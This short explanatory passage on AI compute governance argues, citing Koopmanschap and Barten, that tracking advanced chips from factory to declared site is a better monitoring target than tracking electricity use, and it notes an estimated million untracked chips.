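Chips are a better target for monitoring than power. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Hundreds of utilities sell electricity, and at least 22 manufacturers have large orders for data center generators. An agreement that tracked every new chip from the factory to a declared site would work the same way whether the site was on or off the grid. Power monitoring would then be useful mostly for finding chips sold before tracking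 began. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million of those chips may be unaccounted for.
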